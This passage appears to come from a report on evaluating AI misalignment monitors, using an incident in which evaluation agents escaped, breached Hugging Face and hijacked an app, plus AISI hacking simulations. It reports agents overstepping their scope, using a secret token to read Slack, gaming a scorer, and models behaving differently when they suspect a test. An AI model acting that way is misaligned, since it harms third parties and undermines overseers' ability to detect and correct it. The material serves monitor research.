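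MALT could still help show whether a monitor developed on planted deviations also catches spontaneous ones, which Storf and colleagues left open. Evaluators could develop a monitor only on planted deviations, stop adjusting it, and then run it on MALT's 103 natural cases of reward hacking. If it caught 85, its recall would be 83%, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%. That would be evidence of transfer to rule-breaking in pursuit of a better score, which is close to what happened in July. It would provide little evidence about covert sabotage.

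### Judges and simulated deployment

Evaluators can also show a judge a real run and a planted one, and ask which is real. A judge that cannot tell them apart will be right about half the time. If it is right in 110 of 200 pairs, the 95% interval for its accuracy is 48% to 62%, which includes 50%, so it may be guessing. The STRIDE method for writing synthetic transcripts uses a similar judge to improve its drafts.

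Planted and real deviations may differ even if a judge cannot tell them apart. The monitor may detect cues that the judge misses, such as the formatting tags that revealed some inserted messages in the prefill study. The judge also considers the whole run, most of which is unrelated to the deviation, so realistic server replies could make a run convincing even if no real agent would commit the deviation in it. Conversely, a judge might recognise every planted run by its tidy file names, even if those names do not affect the monitor's verdict.

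In its deployment simulation, OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks with Astra. The requests were real and any deviations were spontaneous rather than planted, so evaluators could model planted deviations on cases such as the agent that used a secret token to read Slack messages.

However, evaluators can't calculate recall from the simulation, because the monitor picked out the 34 cases graded as serious. They would have to find further cases another way, such as by checking a random sample of unflagged tasks. They would also need different requests to represent vetted security work, since this simulation consisted of coding by OpenAI's staff.

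### Replaying the incident

OpenAI did not run its misalignment monitors on the July evaluations, but it later applied its current monitoring to the record of those evaluations. It reports that the system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team "more than a day" before agents breached Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, Auto-review, the model that checks a coding agent's actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tried.

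A replay tests a monitor on deviations that no evaluator designed, at the scale at which they happened. But OpenAI's investigators had already studied the incident and improved their monitoring's recall for the behaviours they found there, so the result is closer to a score on training cases than on new ones. A fairer test would use a monitor that was frozen before the incident or tuned on a different one.

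Agents reached the internet on 8 July and Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, so a page more than a day before the breach could still have come as much as two days after the first escape. On 9 July, an agent took over another company's application, hosted on the cloud platform Modal. OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something concerning, but this target doesn't cover the time between an escape and its detection.

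Replaying the attack does not measure false alarms. The clean cases needed for that may already exist. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments and that only about 1,200 used the message board. Many of the others were presumably attacking a permitted target, as the evaluation asked. After checking a sample of these runs for other deviations, OpenAI could use them to measure how often its monitor pages staff about authorised exploits.

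A replay also cannot show whether anyone would have acted on the alert. OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to evaluation agents that were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. Another alert on 5 July led them to fix the server, but the leaders in charge of the response did not understand what the messages meant. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive the most urgent alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Evaluators could test whether staff do this by planting a harmless deviation without warning the people on call, then timing how long they take to pause the run.

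### AISI's simulation as an intermediate case

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulated hacking challenges fall between planted deviations and real ones. AISI built the environment, so no outside system was at risk, but nobody told Astra to deviate. Astra's rate of malicious actions fell from 12% (60 of 499 runs) to 0.4% (2 of 500) when the scope ruled out internet access more explicitly. The 95% intervals (9.5% to 15.2% and 0.1% to 1.5%) don't overlap, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop.

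The 60 runs could make a useful test set because they involve the kind of offensive security work a vetted tester does, and the deviations are spontaneous. If a monitor caught 54 of them, its recall would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 95%. That is precise enough to show when a monitor that catches 99% of planted deviations does much worse on real ones. The 439 other runs under the same wording could serve as clean cases after someone checked them. The monitor would have to rely mainly on actions, though, because the version of the reasoning that AISI received was often incomplete.

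Explicit terms make deviations easiest to label but produce almost none. At a rate of 0.4%, collecting 60 deviations would take about 15,000 runs. Looser terms produce more, but some will come from agents that read their permission generously, and reviewers may disagree about whether the agent was wrong. A test built on looser terms will mostly measure how well a monitor detects that kind of overreach. The rates also come from one model in one set of challenges, so they are not base rates for commercial work.

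### Models that suspect a test

A model may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. When a model reasons in its chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded, OpenAI calls this verbalised metagaming. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always did this in the honeypot test. It adds that OpenAI does not report how many of those runs ended with the model leaving the honeypot alone. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much of the good behaviour occurred in runs where the model was thinking about how it would be graded.

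OpenAI revised Astra's system card six days after publishing it, partly to address such doubts. In the revision, OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and asks readers to consider the findings on test awareness as well. Transformer describes the honeypot test as essentially a replica of the conditions that led to the Hugging Face incident. Later models may more easily recognise a test that closely follows a famous incident.

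Suspecting a test does not always make a model more careful. The Hugging Face agents knew that they were in an evaluation, and many kept attacking long after they had the answers they needed because of their theories about the scorer. The incident is also an odd example of a "real" deviation, because the harm was real but the agents were taking a test, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's customers have. OpenAI later found that its production software and standing instructions can make such attacks more than 100 times rarer. A vetted tester's agent works for a customer rather than a scorer, and may overreach for other reasons.

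Test awareness affects honeypots more than other kinds of planted deviation. An agent with a private side task will probably deviate anyway, but it may hide the deviation less carefully if it assumes that nothing is at stake, which would make the monitor look better than it is. Deviations that evaluators edit into finished runs from real use avoid this problem, because the agent had no reason to suspect a test when it did the work.
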